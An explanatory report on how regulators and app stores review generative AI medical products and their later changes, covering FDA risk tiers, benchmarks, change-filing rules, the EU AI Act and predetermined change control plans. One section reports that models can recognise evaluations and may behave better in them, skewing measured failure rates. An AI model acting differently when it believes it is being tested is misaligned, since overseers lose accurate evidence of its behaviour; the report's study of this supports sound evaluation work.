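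The risk scheme has two axes, the first of which is how independently the software acts. It might offer information without recommending anything, direct the user towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The second is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital ranks high, although the software only provides information. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks lower than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

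A disclaimer doesn't move a product down the scale. If the software tells someone to double their insulin and adds "talk to your doctor", the FDA still regards the output as directing an action. The agency is considering whether to place products for patients higher than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It also counts unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a developer can't make a chatbot look safe by having it tell every user to go to hospital.

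The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports the two axes, but its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues that the grid should guide how much evidence a manufacturer collects and should not decide a device's legal class or route. The Chamber also complains that nobody can reliably tell where a product belongs, and that a small difference in wording could bring much heavier requirements. Its members would have to meet those requirements, so it has an interest in keeping them light, but its complaint about placement is fair. A chatbot may begin by explaining what angina is and ten messages later tell the user to skip a tablet. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA recognises this problem and sees the line between informing and directing as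 a continuum. It is probably safest to place a conversational product according to the most directive advice it gives in realistic conversations.

### Examining a chatbot like a doctor

The FDA is considering a "competency-based" review similar to the way medical schools assess students. Schools cannot test a student on every patient the student will meet, so they test knowledge and skills, then watch the student with patients. The FDA's review would begin with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), then move to clinical confirmation (evidence from conditions closer to real care). It would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, including its prompts and filters, rather than the foundation model alone.

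According to Innolitics, the paper lists ten things a benchmark might cover. For safety, testers would check whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use without refusing too much, and admits uncertainty. Clinical tests would cover medical knowledge, asking the right follow-up questions, calculations such as doses for patients with weak kidneys, and clear communication. Testers would also repeat and rephrase questions to check that the answers hold up, and compare results for people with different dialects or levels of literacy. If the product is an agent, which carries out tasks in several steps, they would check whether it notices when a tool fails and whether it waits for human approval before doing something irreversible.

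A published benchmark may be a poor test because the model saw the questions during training, the best models all score near the top, or the questions don't resemble real cases. The people grading the answers should be independent of both the company selling the device and the model's developer. The FDA would apply the same condition to a language model used as a grader.

Good benchmark results may not carry over to a busy clinic, so the FDA describes five kinds of clinical confirmation, in increasing order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the product:

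- The company runs the product on records of real patients and examines the answers.
- The product runs alongside normal care, but staff do not see its outputs. This is called shadow deployment.
- Trained actors play patients and talk to the product.
- Clinicians judge how the product handled real cases.
- The company runs a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial.

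The FDA says it might not require a prospective study in every case. It has not decided how large any of these tests should be, or what counts as a good result when several answers are acceptable. The product could be judged against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or against a median clinician, which could be a much lower standard.

Critics disagree about how new this is. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, a post on a blog about FDA law, Lenz (2026) observes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification (checking that they built the product to its specification) and validation (checking that it meets users' needs). Her more serious objection is that the FDA does not discuss how a maker should write the specification for a product with such varied outputs. Without a specification, it is hard to say where the acceptance criteria,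 the results a product must reach before release, would come from.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests general, human-like ability. The Chamber would rather test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, and report where the product fails. This seems right. Someone who passes a medical exam has nearly always picked up a good deal of common sense that the exam doesn't test, and examiners rely on that. But a language model can do very well on exam questions and then make a mistake no doctor would make. A company can also replace a model overnight with a different one of the same name, a problem hospitals don't have with doctors. The comparison with doctors is most useful for suggesting a period of supervised work after the exam.

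### Outside models, later changes and a possible trade

Hall Render points out that when a medical product runs on another company's foundation model, that model may affect when the product refuses a request, how it formats answers and which version customers get. To address this, the FDA suggests the master file mentioned earlier, which would be voluntary. According to Innolitics, the agency would like the file to include the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known failures in health care, its safeguards and any promise to give notice of updates.

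The master file would not authorise the model for any use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. The promise about updates is probably the most valuable item for a product that keeps changing, but the FDA acknowledges that model developers have little incentive to disclose such information. A developer with millions of ordinary customers may not bother with the paperwork for a few medical ones unless those customers require it before they buy.

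Arnold & Porter describe a wide range of possible controls on later changes. The manufacturer might only have to record a small change in its own quality system, but might need the FDA's permission before making a large one. In between, the FDA could agree in advance to certain changes and the tests for them through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA also asks how manufacturers should detect changes that an outside model developer makes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

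The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and looking for gradual loss of performance. Innolitics, which is paid by companies that would benefit, strongly favours the trade. It argues that a premarket study measures one version on one group of patients months before launch, can bankrupt a small company, and misses failures that only appear in use. Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with it. The agency has said before that later data could fill gaps in the evidence at approval, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on that. She adds that the FDA may need new legal authority for the monitoring.

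Suppose an AI product seriously harms one patient in 200. A study of 300 patients would have about a 22% chance of including no such harm ($0.995^{300}$). If the FDA skips the study and 30,000 people use the product, about 150 of them will be seriously harmed unless somebody intervenes. Good monitoring could reveal the problem after the first few hundred patients, nearly as quickly as the study. But if monitoring is poor, the problem might never be found, for instance because the patients stop using the product and see a doctor who doesn't ask about it. Relying on monitoring instead of a study is therefore reasonable for products whose mistakes show up quickly and can be corrected, such as one that drafts letters for a nurse to read before they go out. It is much harder to defend for a product that tells people at home whether their chest pain is serious.

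The paper attracted more than 500 comments, and the advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products, arguing that the makers are best able to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). Even before the paper came out, the device makers' lobby AdvaMed held that the FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes (RAPS, January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*). In early November 2026, the FDA still planned to develop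 a policy (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

### Testing the largest models before release

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, run their own tests before release and publish many of the results in a document called a system card. The tests typically cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, and whether it deceives people or oversteps its instructions. The developer usually writes the tests, runs them and decides whether the results are good enough.

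Governments have set up institutes that test some of these models too, notably Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late 2024, under their earlier names, the two jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and the strength of its safeguards. Anthropic gave them access voluntarily and kept the decision on whether to release the model.

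Outside testers have often had little time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for some safety tests, whereas one person who tested GPT-4 before its 2023 launch had six months. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, got access to early versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini three weeks before their release in 2025. Three weeks is enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones when the results look strange, or for the developer to fix what the testers find.

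The testers also have a different task from the FDA, which asks whether one product works for its patients. They examine a model that people will use for thousands of purposes, so they concentrate on the worst things it might do for anybody. A model can pass every test of whether it helps with weapons and still give people bad advice about their medicines, so a hospital shouldn't treat a reassuring system card as a substitute for testing its own product.

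### Why a good test result promises less

Testers often use a simple rule to interpret a clean result. Suppose they try $n$ cases drawn at random from real use, and the product fails none of them. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result is about

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because a product with that failure rate would pass all $n$ tests only about 5% of the time. After 1,000 clean tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that would mean up to 3,000 failures a day.

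The rule works only if the test cases resemble real use. A company that makes software for chest scans can come close to this by collecting scans from many hospitals. For a general assistant, nobody knows what next year's users will ask, and people give it harder tasks once they learn it can manage the easy ones. Some users also deliberately look for questions that make it misbehave. If one phrasing in ten million gets round a safety filter, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but a determined user may find it and post it online.

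Another difficulty is that a model may recognize when it is being tested, because test questions often look artificial, with tidy details, invented company names and conveniently placed temptations. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92. OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

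A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which can make the results badly misleading. If a model breaks its instructions in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 0.5%. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct this error, and will make testers more confident in the wrong rate.

More realistic tests help, and the FDA's ideas about clinical confirmation may be more useful here than its benchmarks. In a shadow deployment, the questions come from real patients, so the model has few clues that it is being tested. The method is harder to use with agents, because an agent that normally orders drugs or sends emails must not really do so during a shadow test, and a pharmacy system that never delivers anything is a clue that the agent is being tested.

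## Deciding which changes need a new review

A company that has spent a year getting a product approved may want to change it within weeks. Companies will put off useful fixes if every change requires a full new review, but without any new reviews, the approval will soon describe a version that is no longer in use. Most gatekeepers therefore require a new review for some changes and only a record of the others. The company usually decides which changes need review, because nobody else knows that a change is coming.

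### Apple reviews every new file

Apple reviews every update, so it doesn't have to decide which changes need a new review, but a reviewer with a few minutes still needs to know where to look. Guideline 2.3.1 requires developers to describe new features and other changes specifically in their notes to the reviewer, and Apple rejects generic descriptions. A developer that adds a chatbot can't write only "bug fixes and improvements". This rule takes almost no effort to follow and is worth copying for AI, because it puts the developer's account of the change on record. If the account is false, the gatekeeper can act without proving that the change did any harm.

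Apple treats bug fixes more leniently. A developer that wants a faster review of a critical fix must explain how to reproduce the bug in the current version, which makes it harder to pass off a new feature as an emergency. Apple may also approve a fix that has other, lesser faults.

Leniency toward urgent fixes is riskier with AI than with ordinary software. A programmer can often fix ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a model to stop it recommending a dangerous dose of one drug may also change its answers about other drugs. Even an urgent fix therefore needs a quick check for unintended changes.

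### The FDA's questions for manufacturers

The FDA leaves the first decision to the manufacturer. Its method is set out in the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which covers devices that reached the market through the 510(k) or De Novo routes. A manufacturer must file again if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or if it makes a major change to the intended use. To apply the part about safety and effectiveness, the manufacturer works through these questions:

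1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no new filing.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA cleared? If so, it probably needs no new filing either.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? Does it involve a new or altered safeguard that is needed to prevent such harm? A yes to either probably means a new filing.
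4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, it probably needs a new filing.

If none of the answers indicates that a filing is needed, the manufacturer writes down its reasoning and keeps it in its own records. The FDA sees this document only if an inspector asks for it or if the manufacturer describes the change in a later filing.

The FDA's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. A surgical robot stops moving when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. One manufacturer reduces false alarms by letting the tip of the instrument move further before the robot stops. Because this changes a safeguard against serious harm, the manufacturer has to file for a new review, even though its own analysis found the new limit safe. Another manufacturer reduces false alarms by calculating the movement more accurately and keeps the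 old limit. The FDA's question about safeguards does not require a filing for that change. Larger text on a steriliser's display only has to be documented, but a better algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care needs a filing.

The manufacturer in the heart-rhythm example must file even though it was trying to improve the device, because the FDA counts significant effects in either direction. It does so partly because an intended improvement may not turn out to be one. A manufacturer that concludes a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness must file even if the device passes its usual tests. If it concludes that the change could not, but the tests give unexpected results, it must reconsider whether to file.

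The FDA also tells manufacturers to compare each new version with the version it last cleared, not with the previous release. Suppose a company must file when a product's accuracy falls by more than two percentage points, and ten updates each lower it by half a point, from 95% to 90%. A company that compared each version only with the one before would never file, but comparing with the cleared version would require it to file at the fifth update. Any organization that approves AI models should adopt this rule.

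Other parts of the method suit language models less well. A manufacturer can't show that it has restored a chatbot to its specification if, as Lenz suggests, nobody knows how to write that specification. The word "could" is also very broad when a small edit may affect any answer. The FDA's example of a part from an outside supplier, a new version of another company's blood-oxygen sensor for a patient monitor, is much simpler than a foundation model. The sensor's specifications haven't changed, so the monitor's maker only records the software change needed to recognise it. A model developer can rarely give a similar assurance about a new version, because it doesn't know every medical task its customers use the model for.

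### What manufacturers did under the FDA's rules

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Regulating AI Adaptation* that only 2% of AI devices had reported an update with new data. They collected 567 FDA authorisations, the latest from mid-2023, and identified 416 separate devices among them. They counted a new authorisation as an update if the manufacturer had compared the product with its own earlier AI device of the same type.

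By this measure, 101 devices had at least one update. The most common kind, found in 55 devices, was a new task. For example, one product that detected broken wrists was extended to broken ankles and elbows. Another 21 devices accepted a new kind of input, such as 3D mammograms, and 37 had changes unrelated to the model, such as a new desktop application. Some devices had several kinds of update. Retraining on new data was reported for only six devices, with any indication of the amount of data for only three of those. The typical update came 17 months after the previous authorisation.

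Wu and colleagues suggest that manufacturers earn more by advertising new features than by improving old ones. That is plausible, but their method could detect only updates that led to a new authorisation. A device would not be among the six if its manufacturer retrained the model, decided that it didn't need to file and put a note in its own records. Manufacturers of another 22 devices changed the model without specifying how, and some of these changes may have been retraining. The counts are also out of date, because they predate the FDA's final guidance on agreeing changes in advance and the agency has since authorised hundreds more devices.

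An experiment in the same paper shows why retraining is hard to classify. Wu and colleagues trained models to detect collapsed lungs, using X-rays from three American hospitals. They then retrained each model on 5,000 images from one of the other hospitals. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with a collapsed lung than to one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

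Retraining on the new hospital's images improved performance there in all six combinations but reduced it at the original hospital each time, with an average gain of 0.075 and an average loss of 0.176. For example, a model from the National Institutes of Health scored 0.645 on X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. Retraining on Boston images raised this to 0.883 but lowered the model's score on its original hospital's images from 0.835 to 0.691.

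Boston's doctors would have considered this update a great improvement, but doctors at the original hospital would have wanted the old version back. Including some of the old images in the retraining might have reduced the losses. González and colleagues say this technique has succeeded in preserving what a model had already learned. Still, a company that reports only "retrained on more data" tells the gatekeeper very little about how the update changed the model's performance at each hospital.

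### European rules on significant and substantial changes

In Europe, medical devices are usually examined by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. Manufacturers generally need its approval for changes that could affect an approved device's safety, performance or conditions of use. The EU also has detailed guidance on "significant changes" to software, but it concerns only older devices certified under the previous law. Manufacturers may keep selling these devices for a transitional period if they don't significantly change the design or purpose. A new algorithm typically counts as a significant change, while a cosmetic change doesn't. This gives manufacturers a strong reason not to update older devices, even if an update would help patients.

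The EU AI Act has a similar concept, "substantial modification", for high-risk AI systems. These include AI in many regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring. Before release, they must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a later change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose (the EU's term for intended use). Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new assessment.

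Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release, or to its performance, do not require a new assessment if they were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes them. This is the 2024 Act's wording. The EU amended Article 43 in 2026, and the European Commission's online *Article 43* does not yet include the amendments, so a company hoping to use the exception should check the amended law.

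These rules do not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most of the listed purposes, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body. A substantial modification to a hiring tool may therefore lead only to the company repeating its own assessment.

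Whether a change needs a new review depends largely on what the company planned at the start. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, points out that companies have a strategic choice about how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work but leaves room for later changes, as long as they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

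CERRE illustrates the uncertainty with software that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in shops. The retailer probably makes a substantial modification if it also uses the software to choose staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer uses the software for all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

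CERRE recommends listing examples of changes that do and don't need a new review. It wants to exempt routine updates so that companies aren't afraid to improve their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave the project support or input, and they would benefit from a lenient rule. But the concern about discouraging updates is reasonable.

EU product guidance allows a shorter reassessment in which the manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that the change doesn't affect. This works well for a machine with a new guard, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model because retraining can worsen aspects of performance that nobody meant to change, as the X-ray experiment shows.

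Rules that cover one product at a time can also miss changes that cause harm through another product. In another of CERRE's examples, one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second system monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises fewer alarms for those the first system rated low-risk. The first system's maker then releases a planned update that makes its estimates more accurate. But the second system's maker tested it with the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it. A gatekeeper could require companies to announce even minor updates to anyone whose products use their systems' outputs. According to CERRE, the AI Act gives little guidance on how companies should notify each other.

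### Rules for updated frontier models

Developers of the most capable foundation models face separate rules, mainly about catastrophic risks. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" but not to the AI systems built on them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that signs must submit a report on the model's risks and safeguards before release and update it as the risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

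The developer must update the report when something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could all do this by making the model more capable. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This regular deadline covers the combined effect of changes that were each too small to require an update.

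California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law doesn't define a substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide. Two companies could therefore make the same change and only one would have to report it. Publishing the criteria at least lets outsiders see whether a company follows them. Neither the code nor SB 53 is a full release gate, because the developer doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the model.

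### Six changes to one assistant

The table below lists changes to a hypothetical iPhone app that asks patients about their symptoms after surgery and tells them whether to call the hospital. The app has 510(k) clearance in the United States and a certificate in Europe, and it runs on a frontier model hosted by another company. The app's maker makes the first four changes, and the model's developer makes the last two. The table assumes that only the interface fix alters the app file, that the EU's high-risk rules already apply, and that the maker planned none of the changes in its original assessment.

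| Change | Apple | FDA | EU device rule | EU AI Act | EU code (model developer) | SB 53 (model developer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface fix: larger text | Reviews the update | Record only | Not significant | Not substantial | Nothing | Nothing |
| System prompt edit: "Keep replies short and don't alarm people" | Nothing to review | New filing if it could affect the advice | Approval if it could affect safety or performance | Substantial if it affects compliance | Nothing | Nothing |
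| Safety filter lets through more questions about doses | Nothing to review | New filing, since a safeguard has changed | Approval very likely | Probably substantial | Nothing, as the filter belongs to the app's maker | Nothing |
| New tool: web browsing | Nothing to review, unless the app file changes too | New filing likely | Approval likely | Probably substantial | Nothing, unless the developer supplies the tool and it adds serious risk | Nothing |
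| Further training of the same model | Nothing to review | New filing if it could affect the advice | Approval if it could affect safety or performance | Substantial if it affects compliance | Updated report if the risks change enough | New report if the developer's own criteria require it |
| New base model | Nothing to review | New filing very likely | Approval very likely | Probably substantial | New report before release | New report on release |

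The prompt edit is the smallest change in the code, but it could be the most dangerous. Suppose the assistant used to tell 98 out of 100 patients with signs of a blood clot to call the hospital, but tells only 90 after an edit meant to make its tone friendlier. Missed cases would rise from two to ten. The medical rules cover this edit, but only if the person writing it realises that changing the tone can change clinical performance. The rules for frontier models don't cover it, because the model is the same.

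The filter change is easier to classify because it closely resembles the surgical robot with the wider limit. The company may have good evidence that the old filter blocked too many harmless questions, but the FDA would still expect a filing. Web browsing is harder to judge in advance because it exposes the assistant to pages that may be out of date or written to manipulate it.

Device law also makes the app's maker responsible for assessing further training, although the maker may never hear about it. Using a pinned version would protect the maker from unannounced changes until the developer retired that version. The maker is much more likely to notice the new base model, and nearly every rule except Apple's applies to it. Yet the new model might give almost the same advice as the old one, and then the least harmful change would get the most scrutiny.

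### Choosing a trigger

A gatekeeper could decide which changes need a new review based on the computing power used to make them, the type of change, the measured change in the product's behaviour, or the harm they might do.

Computing power has the advantage that a developer can estimate it before training starts and an auditor can check it afterwards. But it is a poor guide to the effect of an update. The number of calculations needed to train a model is roughly

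$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights once through 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about $4 \times 10^{17}$ calculations. That is less than one part in 200 million of SB 53's threshold, but it may be enough to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. Edits to prompts and filters need no training at all. Conversely, a long and expensive training run to improve a model's Portuguese might do nothing to its risks. Computing power is therefore better for deciding which developers the rules cover than for deciding which updates need a review.

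A list of change types is easy to apply. CERRE suggests sorting changes by whether they affect the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, or the arrangements for human oversight. An engineer can tell which type an update is before making it, and the company has less room to argue that a change is harmless. But each type includes both trivial and serious changes. Requiring a review for every prompt edit would make the gatekeeper check spelling corrections, but exempting all prompt edits would let serious changes through unreviewed.

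Measuring behaviour is a more direct way to judge whether a change matters. The company runs the same tests on the approved version and the new one, and files for a new review if the results differ by more than an agreed amount. This can reveal the effect of a prompt edit that everybody thought was harmless, but not problems outside the tests. It can also produce many false alarms. If a company tracks 100 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is over 99% even when the product hasn't changed. Harmless differences in format may trigger others, as they did in the comparison of GPT-4 versions.

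The FDA and the AI Act mostly rely on judgements of risk, which can account for the product's purpose. Less precise wording, for example, matters far more in an assistant that advises surgical patients than in one that suggests recipes. But the company makes the judgement first, and it has a reason to find the risk small, since a filing costs money and delays the update. Even an honest company may fail to foresee some harms. A cautious one may file far too often, because almost any change to a language model could affect some important answer.

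An AI gatekeeper should probably combine these approaches. It could require a review for a short list of changes that are often serious: a new intended use, a weaker safeguard, a tool that lets the product act outside the conversation, or a new base model. The company would test every other change, however small, against the last approved version. It would file for a new review if an important result got worse by more than an agreed margin, or if it had some other reason to expect serious harm. It would also log the changes it decided not to file.

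The gatekeeper should then check a random sample of that log instead of waiting for something to go wrong. If 5% of the company's decisions not to file were mistaken, a sample of 50 would have more than a 90% chance of including at least one mistake.

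## Approving future changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains its model every spring can use a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to ask for the FDA's permission once instead of every year. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each new version must pass, and the FDA reviews the list together with the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can release any listed change without filing again, as long as the new version passes the tests. This is appealing for AI models, which may change faster than anyone can review them, but it requires knowing in advance what the changes will be.

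### From a proposal to a law

The FDA proposed these plans in an April 2019 discussion paper on medical software that learns from data. A manufacturer would submit "pre-specifications" of what might change and describe how it would make the changes. A change of intended use would restart the approval process, according to *Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under this section, a manufacturer does not need a new 510(k) or a supplement to a premarket approval for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA may also set performance requirements for the changes and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device stops working as intended. The section covers all devices, including those without software, as Jessica Paulsen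 of the FDA pointed out in *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (2024).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (December 2024) gives the details for AI. It followed a 2023 draft, and the FDA reissued it under the same title in August 2025. The content of the reissue is apparently much the same, since a summary of it by two lawyers, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), describes the same parts and worked examples.

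The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers don't need to have a plan. But a manufacturer that gets a plan authorised must follow it. Departing from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can then ask a court to stop sales or have the product seized.

### What goes into a plan

A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists each change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA recommends that the plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make each change, and whether every customer will get the same version. The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates and versions adapted to one hospital, but it wants to know what limits the manufacturer will put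 on them.

The next part, the modification protocol, explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains where new training and test data will come from and how experts will decide the right answer for each case. Developers must not see the test data while they are building the new version, and the test data should generally come from other hospitals than the training data.
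- **Retraining.** The manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what will prompt retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a measured drop in performance.
- **Evaluation.** The manufacturer fixes the measurements, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, and also checks functions that it did not mean to change.
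- **Update procedure.** The manufacturer explains how it will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it. The FDA also asks whether there will be criteria for a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how one change might affect another, and describes the combined effect of all the changes.

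A change qualifies for a plan if it is meant to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, if the manufacturer can specify and test it, and if the intended use stays the same. The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical devices, including these four:

| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new filing |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for unstable patients in intensive care | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Claiming that the alarm predicts instability before it begins |
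| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use with more smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, judged against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Better detection of misplaced tubes, and use with more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

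In the last example, the manufacturer still has to file even though the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as it detects misplaced tubes. The plan covers only the changes the manufacturer listed, however good the test results are.

The FDA recommends stating on the label that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update may change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the label should describe what changed, how well the device now performs and what data support the change. For example, a hospital that has learned to discount a device's frequent false alarms needs to know when an update has made them rare. The label should not describe planned changes that users don't have yet.

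### Testing one update against a floor

Suppose a program looks for a disease on scans. Its sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom it correctly identifies. Its plan allows retraining if the lower 95% bound on the new version's sensitivity stays above a fixed floor. The manufacturer tests the new version on 400 scans from patients with the disease, and it detects the disease in 368 of them, a sensitivity of 0.92.

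Another 400 patients would probably give a slightly different result. The lower bound allows for this by subtracting a margin that shrinks as the number of scans, $n$, grows. With $\hat{p}$ for the measured sensitivity, a common formula is

$$L = \hat{p} - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.92 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{400}} \approx 0.89$$

The new version passes if the floor is 0.87 and fails if it is 0.90. The number of scans matters too, even when the measured sensitivity is the same:

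| Scans with the disease | Found | Lower bound | Floor of 0.87 | Floor of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 0.867 | Fails | Fails |
| 200 | 184 | 0.882 | Passes | Fails |
| 400 | 368 | 0.893 | Passes | Fails |
| 1,000 | 920 | 0.903 | Passes | Passes |

Using the lower bound gives the manufacturer a reason to collect more scans, because a good version is less likely to pass a small test. If the plan instead required only a measured sensitivity of 0.90, a small test could help a bad version pass. A version with a true sensitivity of 0.87 would reach 0.90 on 100 scans about 23% of the time.

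The plan should also name the formula for the bound. With 736 of 800 scans found, the formula above gives a bound of 0.901, but another standard formula, Wilson's, gives 0.899. If the floor is 0.90, the result passes under the first formula and fails under the second, so a manufacturer that could choose after the test could pick the one that passes.

Setting the floor means deciding how many missed cases are acceptable, which can't be determined by statistics. Among 10,000 patients with the disease, a program with a sensitivity of 0.87 misses 1,300 cases, and one with a sensitivity of 0.90 misses 1,000. Whether the extra 300 are acceptable depends on what happens to those patients next, for instance whether a radiologist also reads every scan. The plan also needs a limit on false alarms, since a program that flags every scan has perfect sensitivity. It needs the comparison with earlier versions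 as well, because if the old version had a sensitivity of 0.95, a floor of 0.87 would let the manufacturer replace it with something clearly worse.

If a version fails, the FDA expects the manufacturer to record the failure and not release the change. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), a post on the same FDA law blog as Lenz's, the final guidance clarifies that only an "unresolvable" failure rules out the change. If the manufacturer investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may test again. Retesting is sensible if, say, somebody loaded the wrong files, but a manufacturer that wants to pass will be tempted to find such a cause.

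Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A version with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.87 has about a 4% chance of passing the 400-scan test with a floor of 0.87. If the manufacturer builds ten such versions and tests each on new scans, the chance that at least one passes is about one in three. Reusing the same scans instead lets developers gradually learn which ones their program gets wrong. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this. A gatekeeper should also ask for a record of every version tested, including the failures.

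### The plans that exist

Few manufacturers have used the option. Of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026) says that 90% of the plans reported a list of modifications and 83% a modification protocol, but only 72% reported all the elements the researchers looked for, which also included an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Of the devices with a notification plan, 70% used the label or instructions and 30% contacted users directly. A doctor who has used a program for two years may not reread its label or instructions, and so could easily miss a change announced only there.

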